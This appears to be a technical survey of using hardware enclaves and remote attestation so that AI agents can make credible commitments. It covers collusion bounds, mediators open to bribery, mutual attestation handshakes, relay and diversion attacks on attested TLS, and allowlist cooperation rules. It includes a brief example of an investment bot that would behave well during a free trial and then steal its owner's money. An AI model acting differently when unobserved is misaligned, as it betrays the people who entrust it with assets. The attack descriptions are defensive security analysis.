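The larger the secret, the more it pays to break the enclave. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the invention among enclaves at several cloud providers, so that any k of them can reconstruct it and fewer learn nothing. If k providers collude, they share ω, but with probability pₖ someone catches them and each loses C. Collusion doesn't pay if

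(1 − pₖ)ω/k ≤ pₖC, or ω ≤ Φ = kCpₖ/(1 − pₖ).

They set pₖ to 1 − (1 − p)^(k^γ), where p is the chance of detecting a single breach. A γ above 1 means larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to notice. Their example has five providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret, with p at 0.5% and γ at 2. This makes pₖ about 4.4% and Φ about 0.138C. They set C at $7.5 billion, a fifth of the estimated present value of all future profits from TEE cloud services, so Φ is about $1.03 billion.

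Other assumptions give much lower limits under the same formula:

| Arrangement | Most valuable secret protected |
|---|---|
| Three providers must collude, γ = 2 | About $1.03 billion |
| Three providers must collude, each breach detected independently (γ = 1) | About $340 million |
| One enclave at one provider | About $38 million |
| One enclave, run by an operator with only $10 million to lose | About $50,000 |

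These figures are rough, as Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge of their own estimate. Nobody has measured p, and the calculation covers only providers, not a thief with no business to lose. Splitting the secret also protects it only until someone has to read it, and the buyer's agent needs all of it to evaluate the invention. Either one enclave reassembles the secret, which returns the limit to that of a single machine, or the enclaves run the agent jointly on the separate shares, which is very slow for a large model.

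If an invention is worth more than Φ, the seller can reveal a part worth Φ and keep the rest. Both sides still gain, as long as the invention is useful in parts.

### Committing to forget

When the enclave deletes a failed negotiation, the buyer's agent in effect forgets what it saw. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, define this kind of commitment for games in general.

In a game tree, the positions that a player cannot tell apart form an information set. Standard theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they did or knew. Schlegel and Sun give a player an extra move, described as taking a pill called X. The pill merges some of that player's later information sets, so the player can no longer distinguish some positions that it otherwise could. The pill provides no new information, leaves payoffs unchanged, and works only once. The player remembers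 taking it but cannot later recover the lost information.

Because the other players see the player take the pill, forgetting works as a commitment and not just a loss of information. With an enclave, they rely instead on the attestation quote, which identifies a program that deletes the data.

One example is a pharmacist who meets the same customer on two days. The customer values a day's supply at v, which is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

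If the pharmacist remembers the customer, the equilibrium price on the first day is 0.3. The pharmacist infers from a purchase that the customer values the product highly, and raises the price to 0.6 on the second day. If the customer doesn't buy, the price stays at 0.3. Knowing this, customers buy on the first day only if v is at least 0.6. A customer with v = 0.6 gains 0.3 either way, on the first day by buying at once or on the second by waiting. Average revenue is 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

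A pharmacist who takes the pill cannot tell a returning customer from a new one, and charges 0.5 on both days. Customers no longer have a reason to hide their interest, so half of them buy twice and average revenue rises to 0.5. But the customers' average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and this loss is larger than the pharmacist's extra revenue.

Forgetting can also help both sides. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in which Alice gives an investment bot a free trial before trusting it with her money. A bot that remembers the trial would behave well until it was over and then steal the money, so Alice never invests. A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over risks being caught if it tries to steal, so it behaves well both times and Alice invests.

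An enclave running the bot would have to block anything that reveals the date, including the size of the account. Deletion also has to cover every copy, including any saved state that the operator could restore. Forgetting works only if the owner never saw the information, since attestation can't make the owner forget it.

### Mediators with interests of their own

Mediated equilibrium assumes that the mediator follows its published rule. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue that research on cooperation between AI agents makes this assumption too easily. They point to blockchains, where mediators can gain large sums by breaking their rules. The party that orders transactions can see what traders are about to do and insert its own trades just before or after theirs. The profit from this is called maximal extractable value (MEV).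 An auctioneer can similarly add a fake bid after seeing the real ones.

They also show what a bribe could be worth, using two drivers at a junction who get random signals from a mediator. A third of the time, the mediator tells A to go fast and B to stop, which gives A 7 and B 2. A third of the time it does the reverse. Otherwise, one driver proceeds with caution and gets 6 while the other stops and gets 2. Each driver averages about 4.33. If B bribes the mediator to let it go fast every time, B gets 7 per round, so it gains from any bribe of less than about 2.67 per round. A can't prove the bribe from a single signal, because an honest mediator would send the same signal a third of the time.

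Attestation is a good defence against a mediator changing its rule. The quote identifies the program, the program draws the signal inside the enclave, and the inputs are encrypted, so the operator learns nothing from them that it could exploit. Stephenson is an author of both this paper and *NDAI*, which proposes such a mediator. But someone can still bribe the operator to restart the enclave until it draws the signal B wants, which would take three attempts on average. The owners can prevent this by choosing the signal jointly, as in Kalai and colleagues' lottery, and by requiring new inputs from both sides after every restart, so that A notices the restarts. The operator must also be unable to restore a saved state.

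False inputs are a harder problem, because a quote shows only how the program handles what it receives. Sun and colleagues note that users may misreport their information to a mediator, and two programs that read each other have the same weakness. Even if both cars at the junction run approved software, an owner can gain by tampering with the sensor so that the car misreads "caution" as "fast". A mediator enclave at least gives both programs the same signal, but it can't force a real car to follow it.

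Attestation also doesn't stop whoever writes the mediator from choosing its terms. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which learning agents could propose contracts, and one agent learned to keep nearly all the gains from cooperation. The other side can read an unfair rule in the mediator's code, but accepting it may still be their best option if whoever wrote the mediator is a Stackelberg leader.

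The host can also halt the enclave or block messages. Schlegel and Sun implicitly allow for this, since they list confidentiality, integrity and attestation as guarantees of TEEs, but not availability. Blocking messages can be profitable if the mediator punishes players who don't delegate. Suppose a mediator for Chicken yields for both players if both delegate, and insists on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A hosts the mediator and drops B's message. The mediator then insists for A, and B, who receives no confirmation, can do no better than yield, so A gets 5 instead of 3.

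A mediator that acts only after receiving input from both sides removes this profit, but it can no longer punish a player who stays away. If the owners put their stakes in escrow beforehand and the escrow returns them when the mediator stops responding, both sides lose only the deal. The host must also be unable to deliver the result to only one side. The impossibility theorem for a single secure processor applies to a mediator on A's own machine, so the output should go to a public ledger. Some platforms run the mediator itself on a blockchain so that no single host can halt it.

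### Choosing between the designs

| | One mediator enclave | Two attesting enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| What each party must trust | The mediator's code, and the hardware it runs on | Its own program, the programs on its allowlist, and the other side's hardware |
| Who can stop the run | The host; either owner can also withhold its input | Either owner, possibly after only one side has moved |
| What is revealed | The mediator's code and the outcome; programs and inputs can stay private | Each program's measurement, and usually its source code |
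| Are programs fixed at the same time? | Yes, if the mediator accepts both before showing either, though an owner can still reveal its own early | No, unless the owners first publish hashes or use a public log |
| How code is updated | Both owners approve each new mediator; agents inside can change freely if the rules allow | Each update changes a measurement, so the other side has to update its allowlist |
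| What one broken machine costs | Both sides' secrets, and possibly both moves | The honest side's payoff, and any secrets it sent to the broken machine |

With two enclaves, a break in A's enclave can reduce B's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 3 to 0, but B's secrets stay on B's machine. A break in a shared enclave can expose everything both sides gave it. Two enclaves are therefore safer when the programs are public and the moves are simple payments. Selling an invention is different because one machine has to hold both the secret and the buyer's agent.

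Who owns the machines may matter more than how many there are. If each owner keeps an enclave on their premises, B relies on hardware that A can open and probe, and A has the most to gain from breaking it. A mediator at a cloud provider keeps both owners away from the hardware, but they must then trust the provider not to side with one of them. The owners could also rent enclaves from different providers, which keeps their secrets apart without giving either owner physical access.

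## Handshake protocols for mutual attestation

Before two enclaves can act on each other's measurements, they must check each other's quotes and share an encryption key that nobody else holds. They do this through an exchange of messages called a handshake. Engineers have designed many handshakes that include attestation, and since 2025 researchers using formal verification tools have found flaws in several that companies had already built into products.

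### Roles in remote attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has published a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document describes three main roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, which for an enclave is the quote. A verifier appraises the evidence and produces an attestation result. A relying party uses that result to make a decision, such as whether to send a payment.

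The verifier appraises evidence by comparing it with reference values, such as measurements of approved programs. A set of these values is called an allowlist. An endorser, usually the hardware maker, vouches for the key that signed the evidence.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier and gets back a signed result, which it can show to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier.

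Both models save an agent from having to understand every vendor's quote format. They also add a third party that could wrongly approve a program, or prevent deals by going offline. Agents can avoid this by using a variant in which the relying party is its own verifier. With mutual attestation, each enclave then has all three roles:

| Role | When A attests to B | When B attests to A |
|---|---|---|
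| Attester | A's enclave | B's enclave |
| Verifier and relying party | B's enclave | A's enclave |
| Endorser | The maker of A's processor | The maker of B's processor |

### Why each enclave must do its own checking

Suppose B's operator checks A's quote with ordinary software and tells B's enclave only whether it matched. A's enclave finds that B is running CliqueBot, so it cooperates. B's operator then falsely reports a mismatch to B's enclave, which defects. B's owner gets 5 and A's gets 0, although both quotes were genuine. A cloud provider colluding with A could cheat B by falsely reporting a match for a program that always defects.

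A therefore needs evidence that B's enclave does the checking itself. The processor must also measure the hardware maker's root key and the allowlist, or the operator could replace them. *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar et al., 2025) sets a similar condition for its handshake protocol, TLS+RA. The handshake code, the application and any security-critical code they depend on must all run inside the TEE, so that the quote covers the code that performs the handshake.

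Including the allowlist in the measurement creates a circular dependency when the two programs differ. A's measurement depends on A's allowlist, which contains B's measurement, which depends on A's. Two copies of CliqueBot avoid this problem because each can get its own measurement from the processor.

In 2022, Guoxing Chen and Yinqian Zhang published MAGE, a solution for programs that differ. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) explains that the owners first hash each program's code without its allowlist and put these partial hashes into a table that both enclaves carry. At runtime, A's enclave calculates B's full measurement by combining B's partial hash with a hash of the table.

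### A mutual handshake, step by step

The following handshake is based on TLS+RA, with labels added to distinguish the two sides. It uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which each side generates a key pair, sends its public key, and combines its own private key with the public key it receives. Both sides arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper who sees only the public keys cannot compute.

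1. A's enclave generates a fresh key pair and a nonce. It sends B the public key, the nonce and a list of quote formats it can check.
2. B's enclave generates its own key pair and nonce, and computes the shared secret.
3. B's enclave hashes both nonces, both public keys, the shared secret and the label "responder". It obtains a quote with this hash in the data field, and sends A the quote, its public key and its nonce.
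4. A's enclave computes the shared secret and the same hash. It then checks the hardware maker's certificates, the firmware version, the measurement and the data field, and stops if anything is wrong.
5. A's enclave obtains a quote for a hash with the label "initiator" and sends it to B, whose enclave makes the same checks.
6. Both enclaves derive a session key from the shared secret and the messages so far. Each sends the other a short confirmation encrypted with that key.
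7. The enclaves exchange their first moves under the session key, or use it to start a fair-exchange protocol.

Leaving out any part creates an opening for an attack or a misunderstanding:

| Omitted part | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Fresh nonces and keys | An owner replays an old quote after switching to another program |
| Generating the keys inside the enclaves | An owner knows the enclave's private key and can send moves in its name |
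| The keys and shared secret in the quote | An owner obtains a quote from a genuine enclave and uses it for a different program |
| The certificate check | An owner signs a false quote with a made-up key |
| The firmware check | An attacker uses a machine with a known security flaw |
| The measurement check | Any program in a genuine enclave passes, including one that always defects |
| The two labels | An owner without an enclave sends B's own quote back to B |
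| The confirmations | A cooperates without knowing whether B's enclave accepted its quote |
| Encrypting the moves with the session key | An operator replaces a move on its way between the enclaves |

The labels are particularly important for CliqueBot because B's enclave accepts copies of itself, so its own quote carries an acceptable measurement. Without labels, both sides would also put the same hash in the data field, so an attacker could send B's own quote back to B and it would pass every check. The attacker would then share a session key with B, even if it had generated its key pair on an ordinary computer.

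Confirmations do not make the exchange fair, so valuable moves still need escrow or a fair-exchange protocol.

After a successful handshake, A knows that the session key belongs to a program with a particular measurement, running on hardware that its maker vouches for. A does not learn who owns the machine, when B's owner chose the program, or whether the program controls any money. The nonce shows that the quote is recent, but the measurement may be much older. A virtual machine that started a month ago can still produce a fresh quote with its original measurement, even if an attacker has since exploited a bug in it.

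### Which side reveals its measurement first

In this handshake, B sends its quote before it knows anything about A, so anyone with an ordinary computer could start a handshake, collect B's quote and disconnect. Reversing the order would expose A's quote in the same way. Birkholz and colleagues write that when both sides attest, one side's evidence must typically be safe to share with an untrusted party, or the exchange cannot start.

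A stranger that recognises the measurement learns which program B is running and can choose its own program in response. The firmware version may also reveal which known attacks would work on B's machine.

Encrypting the quotes hides them from eavesdroppers, but not from a stranger who takes part in the handshake. An eavesdropper can still sometimes work out what a quote contained from the outcome. If B is known to cooperate only with copies of CliqueBot, anyone who sees the deal go ahead can infer that A is running CliqueBot too.

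With the passport model, B could show A a verifier's signed statement that B's program is approved, without revealing the program's measurement to A. But the verifier would see the measurement, and A would have to trust the verifier's judgement. Anonymous attestation, as in Intel's SGX, hides the machine's identity but not, by itself, the program.

### Attested TLS

Most internet software already uses the Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol to set up encrypted connections. A server using TLS presents a certificate that confirms its domain name, and proves that it holds the matching private key. A quote adds evidence about the software the server is running.

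Using TLS and attestation side by side doesn't prevent relay attacks. Weinhold and colleagues describe one in which an attacker has stolen the private key for a server's certificate and set up a fake server. When a client connects and sends a nonce, the attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine enclave and returns the resulting quote. The client sees a valid certificate and a valid quote, but its encrypted connection ends at the fake server.

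Attested TLS tries to prevent such attacks by linking the quote to the connection. The IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) sorts the designs by when attestation takes place:

| When | Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the TLS handshake | The certificate contains a quote made in advance | No extra messages | The quote is not fresh for each connection |
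| During the handshake | The handshake messages carry a fresh quote | No extra round trip | The keys for application data do not exist yet, so the quote cannot cover them |
| After the handshake | The two sides exchange quotes over the finished connection | The quote can cover the connection's final keys | Extra messages and delay |

The best-known design of the first kind is RA-TLS, which Thomas Knauth and colleagues at Intel published in 2018. The enclave puts the quote inside a certificate that it signs itself. Sardar (2024) calls the protocol widely used and names Gramine and Open Enclave, two toolkits for enclave software, among the projects that adopted it.

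The IETF proposals handle attestation after the handshake with exported authenticators, an existing TLS feature for presenting further credentials over an open connection. An IETF (2026) draft describes how applications can exchange authenticator messages without changing TLS.

### Connections to the wrong machine

In 2025, the IETF was considering a draft standard for attestation during the TLS handshake. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, modelled it in ProVerif, a tool that checks security protocols against an attacker who controls the network. They found that the draft broke TLS's authentication of the server.

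*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) explains that both this draft and RA-TLS send evidence where TLS would normally send the server's certificate. The client can check what code the server is running but can no longer check which server it has reached, so an attacker can divert the client to another machine. The paper proposes attestation after the handshake, which leaves TLS's identity check in place.

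Suppose an attacker diverts B from A's enclave to C's enclave, which runs the same version of CliqueBot. The programs match, so both cooperate, but B may have wanted something only A can provide. C's enclave might also have no money in its account. B can guard against this by checking A's certificate as well as the quote, or by requiring the quote to cover the address of A's account.

### Relayed evidence

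Even with diversion fixed, evidence can come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven ways to link a quote to the TLS handshake. The quote covers a client's nonce, the server's public key, a value TLS derives early in the handshake, or some combination.

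Researchers used ProVerif to test whether seven attestation methods tie the evidence to the same connection as three secrets: the Diffie–Hellman secret, the key for handshake messages and the key for application data. They report that all seven are insecure against relay attacks. They conclude that attestation during the handshake may be unable to protect the key for application data on its own, and recommend attestation after the handshake.

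Several developers have acted on the findings. Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, published a security advisory in March 2026. The original IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors in July. In September, Privasys moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. The vulnerability has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, the notorious 2014 bug in TLS software.

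The published attack on Cocos AI requires the enclave's private key, so how serious the problem is depends on how easily an attacker can get that key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that a relay attack on a well-designed protocol works only if this key or the hardware's attestation key leaks. Under its assumptions, leaking either key would take a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply, in effect, that software can also leak keys or generate weak ones. They cite a flaw that made some AMD processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success.

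*TEE Anchor* proposes that a trustworthy organisation certify that a machine is in a place where physical attacks are infeasible. This could work for a cloud provider, but not for a machine that A keeps on its own premises.

TLS+RA prevents many relay attacks by including the shared secret in the quote's hash. An attacker between the client and a genuine enclave has to run a separate key agreement with each. This produces two different secrets, so the genuine enclave's quote contains a hash that the client will reject. The protection holds even if the attacker has stolen the key for the server's TLS certificate, but it would fail if the attacker obtained the enclave's private key for the current session.

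Weinhold and colleagues support this with an informal argument, and their method is not among the seven in the ProVerif study. Their work and that study nevertheless agree that a quote needs to cover a shared secret. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach. Its system attests that the server's temporary TLS key came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. It requires no changes to the application or its TLS software.

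The IETF has not settled the dispute. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) still propose attestation during the handshake in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*. Their design also allows repeated attestation afterwards, which Sardar and his co-authors say would make the earlier step unnecessary. Sardar has changed his position, since he recommended attestation during the handshake as secure and fast in an earlier conference abstract.

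The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat) working group now handles this work. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF group whose charter includes formal analysis. The people who found the flaws recommend against attestation during the handshake. This is not the group's consensus, although the underlying research passed peer review at a security conference.

### Proofs for two attesting enclaves

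The ProVerif study of relay attacks covers only connections where the server authenticates itself. Its results therefore show that some building blocks are unsafe, but do not establish that any mutual handshake is safe.

*Cerisier* does include a proof of mutual attestation. Rousseau and colleagues developed a program logic, a set of rules for proving what code will do, and checked their proofs with a software tool called Rocq. In their example, which uses MAGE, an attacker controls all communication between two enclaves:

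1. Enclave A signs the number 42 and gives it to the attacker to deliver.
2. Enclave B checks that the signature came from A's code, and concludes that the number must be 42.
3. B signs the number 43 and gives it to the attacker.
4. A checks the signature in the same way, and concludes that the number must be 43.

The proof shows that neither enclave can reach a false conclusion, whatever the attacker does. It is difficult because A's and B's guarantees depend on each other. Rousseau and colleagues resolve this circularity with Löb induction, which is closely related to the theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate.

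Both enclaves in the example run on the same machine, and Rousseau and colleagues leave remote attestation to future work. The proof also allows the program to fail or run forever, so it does not guarantee that the handshake finishes. Pass and colleagues' earlier proofs cover enclaves on separate machines, but they assume idealised processors and do not verify the code of a real handshake.

### Delay and data

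Attestation adds little delay if it needs no extra round trips. Weinhold and colleagues measured TLS+RA with one side attesting. A virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP took 6 milliseconds to generate a quote. With a network delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction, roughly the delay between continents, the whole handshake took about 5% longer than ordinary TLS. A separate security chip on a small computer took 210 milliseconds to generate its quote, which made the handshake about 30% longer at the same network delay.

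The AMD quote was about 1 kilobyte, not counting the certificate for its signing key. An ordinary TLS handshake in the same tests sent about 1.5 kilobytes in total. Mutual attestation requires a second quote, which would add roughly another 6 milliseconds on similar AMD hardware, plus the time to check that quote. After the handshake, TLS+RA transferred data as fast as ordinary TLS.

Attestation after the handshake is slower. In one implementation, it needed twice as many round trips and more than doubled the handshake time on the AMD machine once the network delay reached 10 milliseconds. Agents negotiating a large deal would hardly notice the extra time, but it matters more for agents that make many small deals with new partners, or for programs that start afresh for each task.

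*Bellerophon* (Jegan, Cecchetti and Swift) calculates that attestation over a network with a 10-millisecond delay would add 40% to 400% to published start-up times for short-lived programs on Amazon's cloud. The paper's alternative is to encrypt a program so that only a genuine, correctly configured TEE can decrypt it. This removes the need to check a quote at launch, and in the paper's tests it cut the start-up time of a 40-megabyte enclave by 94%. But the method assures only the person who encrypted the program. If B's owner used it, A would still need a quote to find out what B was running.

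### Dependence on hardware makers

Under Intel's older attestation system, a verifier sent each quote to Intel to find out whether it was valid. With Intel's current system and AMD's, a verifier can check the certificate chain itself, so two enclaves that already have the certificates can complete a handshake without contacting either company.

The agents continue to depend on the hardware makers. Jegan and colleagues explain that a maker issues new certificates when it fixes a security flaw, and can make verification fail for a machine it knows to be compromised. A maker that stopped issuing certificates, or revoked valid ones by mistake, could prevent two willing agents from cooperating.

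An enclave also needs a current list of revoked keys, which it receives through its operator. The hardware maker signs the list, so the operator cannot alter it but can still supply an old one. Checking the list's expiry date requires a trusted clock. If B's enclave lacks one, a cloud provider that hosts it and colludes with A could set the clock back and supply a list from before A's key was revoked.

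## Matching code identities to decide whether to cooperate

Once the handshake has delivered a genuine quote, the enclave needs a rule for deciding whether to cooperate with the program it identifies. CliqueBot's rule is the simplest:

```
CliqueBot(peer_quote):
    own = this enclave's measurement, read from the processor
    if peer_quote is genuine and its measurement == own:
        cooperate
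    else:
        defect
```

On SGX, the enclave requests a report on itself from the processor and reads its own measurement from it. The payoffs are the same as in the version that compares source code.

### EConfidante

*It Takes Two to #MeToo* (Harnik, Ta-Shma and Tsfadia, 2018) describes EConfidante, a prototype from IBM Research that uses this rule. EConfidante stores complaints of sexual harassment and passes them to the authorities only when two people have named the same perpetrator. Only the system's enclaves know the key that encrypts the complaints. Before one enclave shares the key with another, it has to establish that the other will not leak the key.

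1. The developers write Intel's public key and the administrators' public keys into the code. They compile it once and publish the binary with its measurement.
2. Each enclave generates a key pair and obtains an attestation report that covers its measurement and its public key.
3. Two enclaves exchange these reports, along with time-limited permits, called leases, from at least k of the n administrators.
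4. Each enclave checks the signatures and compares the other's measurement with its own.
5. If everything matches, the enclave that holds the complaints key encrypts it so that only the other enclave can read it.

If an administrator rewrites EConfidante's enclave program (about 1,700 lines of code) to leak the key, the program's measurement changes and no existing enclave will give it the key. The enclaves compare measurements as CliqueBot compares programs, and handing over the key corresponds to cooperating. But EConfidante doesn't test CliqueBot as a strategy between rivals, because one organisation supplies the program and nobody has to agree on whose version to run.

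All the enclaves run the same program, and after launch the leases assign some to collect complaints and others to search for matches. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent could likewise share one program that contains both roles, as in Tennenholtz's proof of the folk theorem. The measurement would not show which role an enclave has, so neither role could be allowed to defect. *Secure Distributed Applications the DECENT Way* (Zheng and Arden, 2020) objects that combining components like this does not scale to large applications, partly because SGX at the time left enclaves only about 90 megabytes of usable memory.

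### Two programs that name each other

Owners who want to run different programs run into the circular dependency between their measurements. Let X be A's code and Y be B's code, without the measurements they have to recognise. If each program simply contains the other's measurement, then

m_A = H(X ‖ m_B) and m_B = H(Y ‖ m_A),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The owners would have to find two values that satisfy both equations at once. With a secure hash they can only guess, and each guess has a chance of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

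One solution is to load the list of acceptable measurements after launch. Each program contains a public key and accepts any list signed with the matching private key. Zheng and Arden point out that every component has to trust the signer, and that it would be catastrophic if someone stole the signer's key. The thief could sign a list that includes a program that always defects, and every other program would accept that list.

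Another way is to identify programs by their developer. An SGX quote contains a hash of the public key of the developer who signed the enclave, and this hash is the same for every program signed with that key. A's program can accept any program from that developer, but this includes old versions with known flaws. If the developer is B's owner, they can also sign a program that always defects, and A will cooperate with it and get 0.

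### MAGE

*MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020; conference version 2022) avoids the circle without a trusted signer. It relies on how SHA-256, the hash function behind SGX measurements, processes data. SHA-256 reads data in 64-byte blocks and keeps only a 32-byte running value and a count of what it has read. Anyone who has these two numbers and the remaining data can finish the hash without seeing the earlier data.

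1. Each owner reserves a space at the end of its program, which the processor will measure last.
2. Each owner computes the running value for everything before that space. Call these values x for A's program and y for B's. Neither depends on what will go in the reserved space.
3. The owners inspect each other's programs and exchange x and y, along with the counts and the position of the reserved space.
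4. Both owners put this information into the same table, T, and place an identical copy in each reserved space. The final measurements are m_A = H(X ‖ T) and m_B = H(Y ‖ T).
5. At run time, A's enclave takes y from its table and continues the hash over T, which it can read in its own memory. The result is m_B. B's enclave computes m_A from x in the same way.

A 4-kilobyte table has room for 85 programs. The table and the code that uses it add 62 kilobytes to each enclave. Chen and Zhang's prototype took about 22 microseconds to derive one measurement on a laptop.

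*πRA*, by Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese, proves MAGE secure in a mathematical model that treats attestation as a perfect cryptographic operation. The proof revealed a limitation that the original MAGE paper had not mentioned, which is that a measurement identifies a program but not a particular running copy of it. The same limitation applies when two CliqueBots compare measurements.

Suppose A's program sells an exclusive licence to the first buyer and refuses everyone else. A's owner starts two copies, and each sells the licence to a different buyer. Both buyers see the correct measurement. A single client can agree on a session key to make sure all its messages reach the same copy, but two buyers have to coordinate. Lanckriet and colleagues suggest that the parties run a joint key exchange or keep a table of the enclaves' public keys. The buyers could also insist on a public ledger that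 records only one sale.

### Allowlist strategies

CliqueBot is an allowlist program whose list contains only its own measurement. When A's program meets program C, the payoffs depend on both lists:

| | C lists A | C does not list A |
|---|---|---|
| A lists C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A does not list C | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of the original Prisoner's Dilemma, with listing in place of cooperating. If A lists C without checking C's list, A can get 0 while C gets 5. A's owner therefore needs to know which programs C will cooperate with, as well as what sort of program C is.

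When is mutual cooperation between two allowlist programs an equilibrium? Suppose A runs p, B runs q, and the programs list each other. If A's owner switches to a program that is not on q's list, q defects and A gets at most 1. If A's owner switches to one that is on q's list, q cooperates. A then gets 3 if the new program cooperates with q and 5 if it defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

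- p and q list each other, and
- every program on q's list always cooperates with q, and every program on p's list always cooperates with p.

The condition on the lists applies even to programs that nobody is running. If q lists both p and C, and C does not list q, then A's owner can replace p with C and get 5.

In a larger group, any two programs that list each other are in equilibrium if every listing is mutual. The lists do not have to be identical. For example, p can list q, and q can list p and r, as long as r lists q. Then p and r will defect against each other, but neither can exploit q.

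A longer list lets a program cooperate with more partners, but one bad entry breaks the equilibrium. If each of the 85 programs in a MAGE table independently has a 1% chance of a bug that lets its owner defect, there is about a 57% chance that at least one has such a bug.

Suppose a fraction w of A's partners run a new version that A has not yet listed, and A cooperates successfully with all the others. If A doesn't list the new version, it averages 3 − 2w. Suppose also that the new version has a flaw with probability d, and that if A lists it and it is flawed, every partner will switch to it and exploit the flaw. If A lists it, A averages 3(1 − d), so listing is worthwhile only if d is below 2w/3. For example, if 6% of partners run the new version, the probability of a flaw has to be below 4%.

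### Lists that the measurement does not cover

If the owner of C compiles C's list into the program, the measurement covers the list, and A's owner can read the list in the source code. If C loads its list as configuration after launch, the measurement is the same whatever the list contains. A's owner could then read the source, find a correct allowlist program, add it to A's list, and still get 0 because the operator of C left A off C's list.

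Zheng and Arden describe a related problem with secrets. A sends customer data to B's enclave, whose program passes the data only to approved analysis tools. A has reviewed B's program, and its check of B's measurement succeeds. But B's operator supplies the list of approved tools at launch and includes one that copies all the data to the operator's disk.

Their framework, Decent, lets each enclave load its list after launch but makes the list part of what the enclave proves about itself:

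1. The enclave loads a list of measurements, each with the service that the program may provide. It cannot change the list without restarting.
2. It obtains a certificate that binds its measurement, its public key and the full list together.
3. Two enclaves connect only if their certificates are valid, each has an approved measurement, and their lists are identical.

An operator can load any list it likes, but honest enclaves with a different list will refuse to connect. The measurements don't depend on the list, so listing them isn't circular. Requiring identical lists is stricter than the equilibrium condition above, but it protects data that passes through several enclaves, because A's list names every program that could receive the data. Zheng and Arden used ProVerif to verify the secrecy and authenticity of application data.

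### Builds that others can reproduce

Harmless changes can alter a measurement, including a new compiler version or a timestamp that the build process inserts. Chen and Zhang note that even identical code and data give a different SGX measurement if the pages load in a different order. A cloud provider's firmware update usually changes the measurement of a confidential virtual machine. A patch to the processor's own firmware usually leaves the measurement unchanged but changes the version number in the quote, which breaks the match for any program that requires one exact version.

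An unexpected change can hurt the side that made it. Suppose B installs a new version that still lists A, but A lists only B's old version. A defects and B cooperates, so A gets 5 and B gets 0, although neither owner wanted this. If B's program cooperates only after A's enclave confirms a match, both defect and get 1 each.

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets identical bytes. An owner can then check a published measurement before adding it to the allowlist, as *Kettle* (2026) describes.

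Few owners could do this with current software. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV, and found that 91% were not reproducible. For 80% of the deployments, the developers had not provided both the source code and a reference build to compare against. Some technical causes, such as timestamps, are easy to fix. Reproducibility is harder to achieve when several organisations contribute to a project and none controls the whole build environment.

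EConfidante avoids part of this problem by compiling the program once and distributing the binary, so all copies have the same measurement even if no one else can reproduce the build. This is enough for two CliqueBots to recognise each other, but not for an owner to know what they will do. If A's owner supplies the only binary, B's owner has to inspect the machine code or trust that it matches the source.

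*Kettle* also discusses builds that run inside a TEE. The hardware signs a statement of which source went in and which binary came out, so B's owner can check the signature instead of repeating the build. This takes less work than rebuilding, but B's owner must trust the TEE that ran the build and needs a trusted measurement of the build program itself. According to *Kettle*, the designers of one such system recommend making the build program reproducible but leave this to future work.

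### Updates

MAGE does not support updates. If one program in the group changes, the developers have to put a new table in every other program, which changes all the measurements. Chen and Zhang chose this because a new version may behave differently, and the other developers should inspect it before trusting it.

EConfidante's enclaves give the key only to copies of themselves, so an updated program can't receive it. Harnik and colleagues propose an exception that the developers would have to write into the original program. If enough senior people sign special leases, an enclave will give the key to a program with a different measurement. They acknowledge that this undermines the system's security premise, since those people could approve a program that reveals the complaints.

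Decent uses an enclave called a verifier to approve new programs. Everyone's allowlist includes the verifier's measurement, and the verifier signs certificates for new programs according to fixed rules. For two rival owners, the rule could be that both must approve the new measurement. Existing enclaves can then accept the new version without restarting. But the equilibrium condition now applies to every program the verifier might approve, so the owners have to examine its rules as carefully as they would an allowlist.

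Owners who prefer signed lists can give each list a version number and have their enclaves refuse any list older than the latest one received. The enclave must store that number where its operator cannot roll it back. Before moving, two enclaves can also compare their lists and both use the newer one, which avoids a one-sided defection when only one side has received an update.

A public log of approved measurements, called a transparency log, makes it harder for a signer to approve a bad program in secret. Each enclave accepts a new measurement only with proof that the log contains it. If the signer approves a program that defects against A, A's owner can find the approval in the log. The log does not block the approval, so A's owner needs time to react. A mandatory delay before new entries take effect would provide that time, if the enclaves have a trusted clock.

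### Revocation

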